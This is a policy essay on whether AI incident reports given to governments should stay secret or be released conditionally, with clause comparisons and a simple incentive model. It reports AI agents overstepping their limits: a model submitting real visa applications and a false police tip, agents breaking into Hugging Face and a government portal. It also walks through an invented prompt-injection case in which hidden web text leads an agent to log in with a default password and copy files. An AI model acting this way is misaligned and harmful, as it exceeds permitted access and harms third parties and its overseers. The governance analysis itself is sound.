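# Nondisclosure versus qualified disclosure for sharing AI incident reports with governments

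## Incident reports and the choice between secrecy and conditional release

When an AI company reports to a government that one of its systems has gone wrong, the two must decide who else may see the report. Under nondisclosure, the government keeps the report secret unless the company agrees to release it. Under qualified disclosure, the government may share or publish it on stated conditions, usually after hearing the company's view. Aviation regulators and intelligence services have faced similar choices for decades. The question became practical for AI in the United States in October 2026.

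That month Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the State Department that a model under test had filed 20 visa applications on the department's live website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted that. All 20 applications were incomplete, and the department processed none. Anthropic disclosed other episodes at the same time, including one in which a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

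The public accounts of these episodes cover most of what an incident report can contain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that the model sent the police tip on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said that the model had apparently "only been producing example content for the task" and had not meant to mislead anyone. The police website's spam filter stopped the tip from reaching detectives, and Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. Staff found most of the cases by reviewing test transcripts, which the company began doing in July.

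Anthropic did not name the outside organisations in its published report because some of them asked it not to. The State Department and the Philadelphia police still spoke publicly.

### Incidents, near misses and reports

Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes the limits its operators set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Legal definitions are narrower, and they disagree. In their survey *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union's AI Act both define incidents by harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also accepts "near harm". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near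 misses as incidents.

The visa forms harmed nobody, so a harm-based definition would probably leave them out. They fit much better under the voluntary guidance that the US National Security Agency, the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published later in October 2026. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not this affects anyone outside the company. The definition also matters for secrecy, because a law that protects incident reports covers only what it counts as an incident.

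An incident report is the account of an incident that a developer gives to a government body, whether voluntarily or because a law requires it. The company that wrote the report, and whose system was involved, is the originating developer. The government body is the receiving agency, and sharing the report beyond that agency is onward disclosure. Industry usage is slightly narrower. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reserves "incident reporting" for formal one-way notices from company to authority after a defined event. The Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, calls the looser two-way exchange of findings and warnings "information sharing".

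### What a report contains and who wants it

Sidhu and colleagues compared the reporting frameworks of the European Commission, the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Four elements recur: the timeline, the systems involved, the causes and the impact. Failed safeguards and staff knowledge are not separate elements, but a reader can often infer them. The survey's own template has fields for "known limitations or safety measures" and the date of detection. Together, the two answers reveal much of what the company already knew.

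| Element | Who would want it | What its release could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Victims, legislators, litigants | Reputation, and legal position if the company was slow to tell anyone |
| Model and system version | Customers and governments that run the same model | Security while the flaw is still open; sales |
| Root cause | Other developers, security agencies | Trade secrets about training and design |
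| Failed safeguards | Other developers, evaluators, insurers | Security, because the description can guide an attacker |
| Victims | The public, litigants | The victims' own privacy and reputation |
| What staff knew and when | Plaintiffs, prosecutors, regulators | The legal position of the company and of individual employees |

The Philadelphia dates show why a timeline is sensitive. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip, which is a failure of monitoring. It then took another nine days to tell the police, even though someone at the company knew about the tip. For the visa forms, even the year is unclear. PJ Media dates 19 of the 20 to August 2025, which would mean a gap of about fourteen months, while Hoefer gives only the month. Legislators have pressed for this kind of detail in a letter to Anthropic about three earlier incidents, published by Rep. Casar's office. They asked for a complete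 timeline and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

The root causes in an incident report are the part other developers can use, but also the part most likely to reveal how a company works. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made the model excessively flattering. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) retell OpenAI's explanation that several training changes, meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. Any rival would want to know this, and it also partly describes OpenAI's training process.

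Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have still more, including activity logs and the agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. Public incident databases rarely contain such material because they depend on voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues separate what a report should include from what the developer should keep and hand over when an investigator asks, so the agency's files contain the second kind of material only if someone requests it.

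How much of an incident report a government needs to pass on depends on what it plans to do with the report. Under *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), a provider would notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could then order all relevant AI providers to change their security and safety procedures. The agency would need to tell those providers what caused the incident, but not which company had it. A victim seeking compensation would need the company's name and the dates, and may have little use for the technical details.

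Victims can have their own reasons for wanting silence, as the request to Anthropic shows, and a developer's veto does not necessarily protect them. Removing names may not be enough either. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends replacing narrative text with broad categories that each cover enough reports, because a rare combination of categories can identify the people involved. This problem must be worse for developers, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and a report that describes an unusual test in any detail will often identify one of them.

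Reports also become more sensitive over time. The European Commission asks for a likely cause in the initial report and the definitive cause in the final one. An agency could therefore share early warnings more freely than finished analyses, although early warnings are more likely to contain mistakes. Sidhu and colleagues list the purpose of incident reports among the field's open problems, and until governments settle it, nobody can say how much a report should contain.

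### How much say the developer keeps

A consent right gives a developer the most control, because the developer can veto any onward disclosure outside a list of agreed exceptions. That veto is the core of a nondisclosure agreement. A consultation right is weaker, since the agency must hear the developer's views before passing the report on but makes the decision itself. Under a notice right, the agency only has to tell the developer about the disclosure and can ignore any reply. A developer with none of these rights may not learn of the disclosure until it is publicly reported.

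"Qualified disclosure agreement" does not appear to be a settled term in law or AI policy. It is a descriptive label for an agreement that lets the agency pass on information under stated conditions, such as consulting the developer first. Pistillo and Stix (2024) discuss several elements of such an agreement under other names in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. The closest to an established phrase is "coordinated disclosure". O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) use it for a scheme in which a clearinghouse collects evidence of dangerous AI capabilities and passes noteworthy reports to defenders, the organisations in a position to act on them. The scheme deals with what a model can do, so it applies to incidents only by analogy.

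In the visa case, a consent right covering the State Department would have let Anthropic stop the department's spokesman from giving out the number of applications. A consultation right would have let the company give its views first, and a notice right would have given it advance warning. But the department was also the victim, and victims ordinarily know something of what happened to them. An agreement about a report does not obviously cover facts that the agency could find in its own server logs.

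Besides the developer's say, an agreement can specify who receives the information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how an agency might share summaries of common events with enforcement agencies, other agencies, companies up and down the supply chain, or the public. An agreement can also set the level of detail. Intelligence agencies write "tearlines", portions of a secret report that give its substance without identifying sources or methods, and Pistillo and Stix suggest that government AI safety institutes could do something similar. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies give regulators or independent evaluators fuller, non-public reports in addition to what they tell the public. Finally, an agreement can restrict how recipients use the information. When the members of the Frontier Model Forum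 agreed in March 2025 to share safety information with one another, they limited recipients to using it for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents.

### Contract, statute or secrecy marking

A promise of confidentiality may rest on a contract, a statute or a secrecy marking. The parties to a contract can tailor it to a single report, but it binds only them. Legislation, including laws that let the public demand government documents, generally overrides it.

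A statute covers every company in its scope without negotiation. Pistillo and Stix cite the EU regulation that set up the European Securities and Markets Authority, a financial regulator. The authority's staff may disclose confidential information only in summary or aggregate form, so that nobody can identify individual firms. No firm can waive that duty on behalf of the others.

Governments, not developers, decide which secrecy markings to apply. The United States can classify information about the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems that bear on national security, and can label less sensitive material "controlled unclassified information". Pistillo and Stix thought in 2024 that the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, most likely marked what developers sent it as "official-sensitive-commercial". Classification strongly protects a document from public release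 because it puts the document beyond the reach of the US Freedom of Information Act. But it gives the developer no veto over sharing between governments. American officials can mark a classified document as releasable to named allies, and it may then circulate among several governments while remaining legally secret. A company concerned mainly about leaks to competitors might accept that, but one concerned about foreign regulators would be better off with a plain contract that requires its consent before the report is shared.

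### Compulsion, confidentiality and immunity

Whether a developer must report, whether the report stays confidential, and whether anyone can use it to punish the developer are separate questions, though people arguing about AI incidents often conflate them. Researchers who design or assess reporting systems tend to treat them separately. Wei and Heim treat the enforcement of reporting, the anonymity of reporters and the action that follows a report as independent choices. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has one indicator for a legal duty to report and another for formal arrangements to share the information or notify the public. Anonymity, in Wei and Heim's sense, concerns who learns the reporter's identity, so a system can keep that identity secret and still publish the report's contents.

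LawAI, a legal research institute, argues for requiring companies to report incidents because they know far more than governments about AI and may be reluctant to volunteer their worst episodes. It also shows that a reporting duty may achieve little if its threshold is unclear. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, LawAI found it far from clear that existing laws required a report.

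A duty to report AI incidents does not determine whether the reports stay secret. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new body overseeing AI, responded to Anthropic's disclosures by declaring that notification was "not optional". According to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish news report that draws on Axios, the Force also demanded immediate and full transparency towards the affected parties and the public. It expected full cooperation with law enforcement but did not specify penalties. The reporting channels that NIST and its partner agencies set out days later were voluntary.

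Immunity usually takes the form of a safe harbour, a promise not to use a good-faith report against the reporter, or to reduce the penalty. Pistillo and Stix collect examples from other fields. EU anti-money-laundering law shields firms and their staff from liability when they disclose information in good faith. In EU cartel cases, the first company to bring sufficient evidence pays no fine. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives part of the penalty for companies that report their own violations. None of these protections guarantees secrecy, so a cartel member that avoids a fine can still have its conduct described in public.

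Secrecy is an equally poor substitute for immunity when the agency receiving the report is a regulator. The EU AI Office can investigate and order corrections, so it could keep a report secret from the public and still open a case based on it. Pistillo and Stix suggest a firewall between the staff who receive information and the staff who enforce the rules. An agency's safe harbour also does not ordinarily protect a company from private lawsuits. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Confidentiality provides some of the protection of immunity here by keeping the report from plaintiffs, though a court may still order the company to produce its own records.

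Proposals for AI combine the three in different ways. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) proposes requiring developers to report near misses, piloting safe harbours to encourage early candour, and ensuring that lessons reach the rest of the industry. The Frontier Model Forum prefers to leave most near misses to voluntary channels. It worries that broad triggers for mandatory reporting would discourage companies from sharing early warnings, and that companies will hold back in a voluntary forum if what they say there can set off a duty to report.

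## How the two agreements work, clause by clause

Developers have signed several agreements with governments since 2024, but most are unpublished. Announcements and press reports describe their subject but usually omit the terms on who may read a report. There appears to be no standard contract for either nondisclosure or qualified disclosure of AI incidents. The main clauses are still fairly predictable, because commercial confidentiality agreements have long covered similar questions.

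### What developers have signed so far

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the US government in 2024. These memorandums gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The institute, part of NIST, has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both companies renegotiated their agreements in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own that May.

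The contracts are unpublished, and the best evidence of their terms is NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from across government may join the tests, some of which can take place in classified settings, and a taskforce of experts from several agencies gives regular feedback. Developers often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Officials outside CAISI may therefore already see sensitive material, but the announcement does not mention incident reports. The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, later deleted its own page about the deal without giving a reason, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

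The UK's AI Safety Institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart under an agreement between the two. The institutes worked together again on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025, according to NIST (2025), and both companies published accounts of the resulting fixes. It is unknown whether either company could have vetoed the exchange, because the UK institute's testing agreements do not appear to be public either.

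The terms of a newer US framework are just as hard to access. In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to the most capable models. Access would be subject to "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The administration finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

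Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, has tried to obtain the framework through a public-records request. In *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), it also asked for the terms on which companies join Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. In a September court filing, Protect Democracy (2026) reported that the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had not acknowledged the request. The White House science office had replied that it could not accept requests sent as attachments.

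The most detailed public description is of an agreement that includes no government. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange only three kinds of safety information: flaws that could compromise a model, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards); threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Forum also lists nine permitted uses, such as generating synthetic training data to close a known safety gap or checking the recipient's own systems for the same weakness. None of them allows a company to use what it learns to make its model more capable in general.

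The Forum has described this agreement but not published it, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares companies' safety practices, found the details of its implementation and use unclear. So far only Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. The Forum is exploring how to share information with governments, but told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". According to CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a Linux Foundation proposal for a wider exchange would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers".

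Anthropic's memorandum with Singapore, signed on 13 October 2026, is the only government agreement here whose public description mentions incident response. Anthropic plans to hold technical exchanges on incident response with Singapore's AI safety institutions and to share research and data with the government, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety*. On the day of the signing, K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, called for "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong (CNA, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*). Anthropic's head of policy for the region promised information "as quickly as we responsibly can" (The Business Times, *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). In practice, these could be weeks apart. The public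 descriptions contain no deadline and no rule on whom Singapore may tell, and the memorandum's text appears to be unpublished.

### The clauses side by side

Since no full text is available, the comparison in this table shows typical terms, and a real contract could mix the two columns.

| Clause | Nondisclosure | Qualified disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| What is confidential | The whole report and usually anything the agency derives from it | The parts that the developer marks, if the agency accepts its reasons |
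| Who in government may read it | Named officials or a single unit | Staff of the agency and of other listed agencies |
| Permitted uses | Understanding the incident and advising the developer | Also warning others and publishing lessons |
| Exceptions | Information that is already public, comes from another source, or falls under a legal demand | Also a list of events that permit release |
| Duration | A fixed term, or no end date for trade secrets | A separate end date for each part |
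| Return or destruction | On the developer's request, where the law allows | The agency keeps the report and returns or deletes raw material |
| Remedies | A claim for breach of contract | Also an independent review of the decision to release |

The definition of confidential information probably causes the most trouble. A developer will want it to cover the agency's conclusions, since a warning drawn from a report can reveal nearly as much as the report. But commercial agreements usually exempt anything the recipient finds independently. If an agency's engineers read about a flaw and then reproduce it in their laboratory, they could call the result an independent finding, although they would not have looked for it without the report. A good contract would specify whether such results count as independent.

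The name of the recipient matters nearly as much. If the contract names the United States government, CAISSI can send the report to the FBI without this counting as onward disclosure. Even a contract that names only CAISSI might offer less protection than it seems to. One reason, described by two former officials in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), is that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer that cares who reads its report would do better to list the positions whose holders may open it and ask for a log of everyone who does.

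Limits on use can protect a developer even when limits on disclosure are loose. An agency might, for example, be free to pass a report to the defence department but promise that nobody will use it to award government contracts. The Forum's nine uses follow this pattern and could be a starting point for an agreement with a government. Anyone who received the information, including a rival receiving a warning, would have to accept the same limits. A government would probably want to add a use for warning a recipient's own customers, which none of the nine clearly covers.

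Most confidentiality contracts do not prevent disclosure when a court or legislature demands the information, and public-records law further limits what an agency can promise. As a compromise, the agency usually agrees to alert the developer first so that the developer can challenge the demand. Even a strict nondisclosure agreement would probably make an exception for immediate danger to life. The broader that exception, the less the two arrangements differ, and nondisclosure with a wide public-safety exception could release more than qualified disclosure with a long list of protected parts.

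A single expiry date suits an incident report badly because its parts can stay sensitive for different lengths of time. A description of a flaw may be harmless once every affected company has installed a fix, while details of a training method could stay valuable for years. Qualified disclosure can give each part its own date. Destruction clauses also work less well with governments than with companies, because agencies often have a legal duty to keep records. Officials can avoid this problem by inspecting activity logs on the developer's own computers without taking copies. The developer may still have to keep the material, since companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must retain incident documents for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute.

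If a company breaks a confidentiality agreement, the other side can ask a court to stop further disclosure, but this is much harder against a state. In the United States, a company with a valid contract can sue the federal government in the Court of Federal Claims, but that court mainly awards money and generally cannot order an agency to keep information confidential. The company would also have to prove its losses from the leak. Officials who disclose trade secrets without authorisation can face criminal charges, though only a prosecutor can bring them. A developer that relies on the June 2026 order alone has even less legal recourse, because the order creates no enforceable right against the United States. Memorandums of understanding, like Singapore's, usually record intentions and impose no enforceable duties.

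The developer's main leverage is that it can stop volunteering reports, unless the law makes reporting mandatory. Contracts can add modest remedies that do not depend on a court, such as requiring the government to tell the developer about a leak within a day and to end the responsible official's access to reports, but none of these can make a published report secret again.

### How a report gets released under qualified disclosure

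Qualified disclosure needs a procedure that first defines which events permit release. The obvious one is danger to other people. Drafters must choose between "imminent" danger, which officials may recognise too late, and "credible" danger, which a determined official could find in almost any report.

Discovery of a similar flaw in another company's model should also count, and a testing centre is unusually well placed to notice one. By May 2026 CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and it has agreements with all five of the leading US developers. If it had promised each of them complete secrecy, it could know that two companies' models shared a dangerous flaw and be unable to tell either company about the other.

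The third kind of event is a set date. The agency publishes a summary after, say, 60 days unless someone gives a good reason to wait. Without a set date, a report that causes no further alarm can stay in a file indefinitely, even if other developers would learn from it.

The agency then prepares separate versions of the report for other developers, victims and the public, because one sanitised version cannot serve them all. The broad categories that *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends would suit the public version, but would do little to help a rival find a bug in its own code. Some privacy methods also add random noise to published counts, which can hide very rare categories.

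The next clause covers notice to the developer. The agency should send the exact text it plans to share, the type of recipient and the planned date, so that the developer can object to particular sentences rather than to sharing in general. The agreement should also limit the grounds for objection, allowing security risks, trade secrets, factual errors and harm to a victim, but not embarrassment.

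The developer's deadline for replying is a compromise between accuracy and speed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports are unreliable when short deadlines assume that a company has already found the root cause. The developer's comments can catch such errors in a warning before another company acts on it. Five working days should usually be enough to check a warning of a page or two, and the agency can treat silence as agreement.

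The agency then decides and gives written reasons. These need only answer each objection in a few sentences, but an official has to put their name to the decision, and any later reviewer has something to examine. Under originator control, the government secrecy rule that whoever produces information decides who else may have it, the agency would have no decision to explain.

The agreement needs an emergency override for warnings that cannot wait. A workable version would let one senior official release information immediately if serious harm is likely before the normal period ends. The official would release only what recipients need to protect themselves, send it only to people who can act on it, and notify the developer at the same time. Busy officials might come to treat every case as an emergency. Publishing the number of overrides each year would expose this, as would having someone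 outside the unit that made the decision review each one.

An agreement between a developer and an agency can easily leave out the victim. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters in October 2026 that the company already lets organisations affected by its past incidents decide whether it names them publicly. OpenAI otherwise publishes a general account of what it found and did, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. An agency could offer victims the same choice, and should tell them about an incident before it tells the public, even if the developer objects.

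### One incident under both agreements

Suppose that on day 0, a Monday, an invented developer called Alder finds that one of its agents misbehaved during a test. Text hidden on a web page made the agent log in to a tax agency's server in another country with a default password and copy some files. The fault lies in a browsing tool that passes text from web pages to the model as though the user had written it. A rival, Birch, uses the same tool. Alder reports the incident to CAISSI on day 1, and on day 3 CAISSI's engineers reproduce the flaw in a Birch model they are testing.

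Under nondisclosure, CAISSI asks Alder for consent to warn Birch and the tax agency. On day 12, Alder's lawyers approve an anonymous warning to Birch but refuse to let CAISSI tell the tax agency, which might sue. Under qualified disclosure, CAISSI sends Alder a notice on day 3. Alder has five working days to object, until day 10, and CAISSI has two more working days to answer. CAISSI sends both warnings on day 14. With an override, it sends them on day 3.

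| Day | Nondisclosure | Qualified disclosure with consultation | Qualified disclosure with an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Alder and CAISSI know | Only Alder and CAISSI know | Only Alder and CAISSI know |
| 3 | CAISSI finds the flaw in Birch's model and asks Alder for consent | CAISSI finds the flaw and sends Alder a notice | CAISSI finds the flaw and warns Birch and the tax agency; Alder hears at the same time |
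| 15 | Birch has known for three days; the tax agency has heard nothing | Birch and the tax agency have known for one day | Birch and the tax agency have known for twelve days |
| 60 | The tax agency knows only if its own staff noticed the login; the public knows nothing | CAISSI publishes a summary that names no company | CAISSI publishes the same summary, and a reviewer has examined the override |

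Birch hears two days sooner under nondisclosure than after consultation. The dates are invented, but this could easily happen, because a willing developer can give consent in a phone call. The tax agency is worse off under nondisclosure. Alder has little to lose from an anonymous warning to a competitor and a good deal to lose from telling a foreign victim, and a consent right lets it allow the first and block the second. The default password also stays in place, so anyone else who discovers it can get in.

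The ordinary procedure takes eleven days, during which Birch's customers are exposed to any web page that uses the same trick. Most of that delay is avoidable. Alder could waive its right to object, or the agreement could include a pre-approved warning that leaves only the name of the affected tool to fill in. CAISSI could also treat the recipients separately. The tax agency needs to know only that an outsider logged in and copied certain files. That reveals almost nothing about how Alder's model works, so little consultation is needed.

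Consulting Alder on day 3 could reveal confidential information about Birch. To explain why it wants to share the report, CAISSI would probably want to tell Alder that a competitor has the same flaw. But CAISSI knows this only because Birch submitted a model for testing, so it should say only that the flaw affects "another organisation". Because there are so few leading developers, Alder may still guess that it is Birch, and Birch may guess that its warning came from Alder.

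Reaching the tax agency could take longer than the table shows. CAISSI would probably go through a counterpart institute in that country, which would have to find the right official. Lehane said that some governments want a deep analysis before they hear from a company, while others want to know at once. An agency can ask its foreign partners which they prefer before any incident occurs, so that it doesn't spend day 3 wondering whether the evidence is good enough.

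Neither agreement stops Alder from giving the warnings itself. If both companies take part in the Forum's scheme, Alder can send Birch the flaw directly, because it falls within the first of the three kinds of information that members share. Alder can also call the tax agency, though it may not do so promptly. OpenAI identified an intrusion by one of its agents into an Australian government health-statistics portal in August 2026, but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox.

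European reporting rules could also inform a regulator of the incident before CAISSI publishes its summary on day 60. If Alder follows the EU's code of practice and the event counts as a serious incident, it must report to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. At least one European regulator would then know by day 15, and CAISSI's promise would not bind it. The code also requires updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. If Alder resolves it on day 30, the final report is not due until day 90, so CAISSI's summary might appear before anyone has settled the cause. If Birch has not finished its repairs by day 60, CAISSI would have a good reason to postpone the technical part.

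## Incentive arguments: what a promise of secrecy buys and what it costs

In the Alder example, the developer had already decided to report. The main argument for nondisclosure applies earlier, when a company has found something embarrassing and must decide whether to tell the government at all. If a promise of secrecy brings in reports the government would otherwise never see, it may be justified even though it prevents some warnings.

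### Why a developer might stay silent

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an early account of what deters developers from reporting. Competitors could exploit sensitive details, such as logs of real incidents. Bad news could hurt the company's reputation and business, and a frank report could expose it to legal liability. A company may also refuse to take these risks until it knows that its rivals will do the same. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the list partly reflects how a developer sees the problem.

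The proposal for coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities, published the same year, adds that companies worry agencies with poor security will leak what they receive. Some of the legal risks it describes are criminal. Someone who prompts a model into revealing nuclear secrets could face charges under the Atomic Energy Act, and the only way to confirm that a model can design an illegal drug may be to make the drug. Few lawyers would let a company report either finding, even in secret, without protection from prosecution.

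Nondisclosure addresses the fears about rivals and the press. It should also bring reports in sooner, because first accounts of an incident are often wrong, and a company that expects the government to publish its first guess has a reason to wait. OpenAI promises to alert affected organisations in Singapore once it is confident an incident has occurred, but has not committed to a deadline, according to The Straits Times. Reports should also be franker, since engineers can describe their own mistakes more freely when only a few officials will read what they write.

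Arms control offers some support for this. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying compliance, as a case where fear of exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting. The comparison is loose, because governments also had military reasons to resist inspections.

Kolt and colleagues proposed "differential disclosure", in which the level of detail depends on the recipient. Only the government would learn how a developer trains its models. Other developers and independent experts would also receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, so the incident reports they see would describe the dangerous behaviour but omit the model's architecture, training methods and data. A developer could also limit the most dangerous findings to certain agencies. The proposal is closer to qualified disclosure than to nondisclosure,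 because rivals and outside experts would routinely receive safety findings.

Kolt and colleagues would protect a developer's reputation by removing its name from what other companies see, though the government would still know it. They concede that readers may still guess the name. The boundary between safety information and trade secrets is also blurry. For example, a new method for making a model follow instructions reduces risk but also improves the product, and Kolt and colleagues leave open whether rivals should receive it.

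### What a veto costs other people

The case for qualified disclosure starts from the developer's incentives. Releasing an incident report embarrasses the developer, while most of the benefit goes to others, such as a rival whose system has the same flaw or a hospital that can switch off the affected tool. A developer with a veto has little reason to consider those benefits, so it will refuse whenever release would hurt it more than help it. It can refuse without acting in bad faith, since its lawyers are supposed to protect the company.

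Companies use their control over publication, although the evidence concerns public statements and outside assessments, not vetoes over government reports. Developers usually give outside assessors access under private contracts, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 and chose not to disclose it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, which may well be right. But a company with a consent right could give an agency the same explanation, and the agency would have to accept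 it.

Giving each developer a veto also makes it harder to publish patterns that span several developers' reports, because the agency needs permission from all of them. If five companies each independently agree four times out of five, all five will agree only about a third of the time.

Secrecy also protects the agency. If it receives a warning and does nothing, nobody outside can tell, because both the report and the agency's response are secret. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for incident reports because the reports might reflect badly on them. A legislature or journalist who can see at least a summary of each report can ask what the agency did about it.

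Even without a promise of secrecy, a report may go no further than the agency unless an agreement requires sharing. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, by Zaheed Kara, uses the Hugging Face break-in as its example. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry, nor do they require an independent investigation. Kara would require an independent investigation of every sufficiently serious incident or near miss. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had done so.

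Developers may report incidents in order to receive information in return. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information only with developers who contribute it, so that others can't benefit without contributing. This works well for general lessons but poorly for urgent warnings. A small company that has never reported anything may be running the same faulty tool as everyone else, and withholding a warning from it does not help its customers.

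### A small model of the decision

Both sides are making claims about quantities, so it helps to write them down. Suppose that reporting is voluntary. A developer that reports gets some help in return, such as technical advice or goodwill, worth *h*. Release of the report would cost it *L*, and the chance of release is *p*. The developer reports if

*h* > *p* × *L*

The public gains *R* when the agency receives the report, because officials can act on it themselves. It gains a further *W* if the agency warns others, which happens with probability *p*. On average, a report is therefore worth *R* + *p* × *W*, and an unreported incident is worth nothing. Raising *p* makes each report more valuable but reduces the number of reports.

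Suppose *h* is 3, *R* is 4 and *W* is 10, and the chance of release is 10% under a consent right, 40% under a consultation right and 90% under a notice right. The chance under a consent right is above zero because leaks, legal demands and emergency exceptions still happen. The table shows what the public gains from three incidents that differ only in how much their release would hurt the developer.

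| Developer's loss if the report gets out | Consent right | Consultation right | Notice right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 6 | 5 | 8 | 0 (no report) |
| 20 | 5 | 0 (no report) | 0 (no report) |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 13 |

Notice does best for the incident whose release would do the developer little harm, consultation for the one that would do moderate harm, and consent for the one that would do great harm. In general, the best probability of release is the highest at which the developer will still report, which is just under *h* divided by *L*. That is about 50% for the middle incident and 15% for the worst one.

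The totals are close enough that different assumptions would easily reorder them. If a warning is worth 50 instead of 10, notice produces 49, consultation 48 and consent only 27, even though notice brings in just one report out of three. If instead the worst incident's report is worth 30 to the agency's own staff, consent produces 41 and the other totals don't change. So nondisclosure suits problems the agency can handle itself, while qualified disclosure suits problems that only others can fix. Most AI incidents are probably the second kind, because a testing centre can study a flaw but can't repair a rival developer's model or change the password on a victim's server.

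Offering each developer whichever right suits its incident would raise the total to 26. But developers know their potential losses and the agency doesn't, so every developer would describe its incident as the damaging kind and ask for a veto. The agreement would have to tie each right to something officials can check, such as whether the incident affected anyone outside the company.

The table probably understates the value of consultation, because it assumes that the developer's comments have no effect on its loss. In practice the developer can ask the agency to remove its name or a detail about training, which may cut the loss a lot without making the warning much less useful. If the loss from the worst incident falls from 20 to 7, the expected loss under consultation falls from 8 to 2.8, and the developer reports. Brundage and colleagues similarly want companies to be able to correct factual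 errors in audits but not influence the conclusions.

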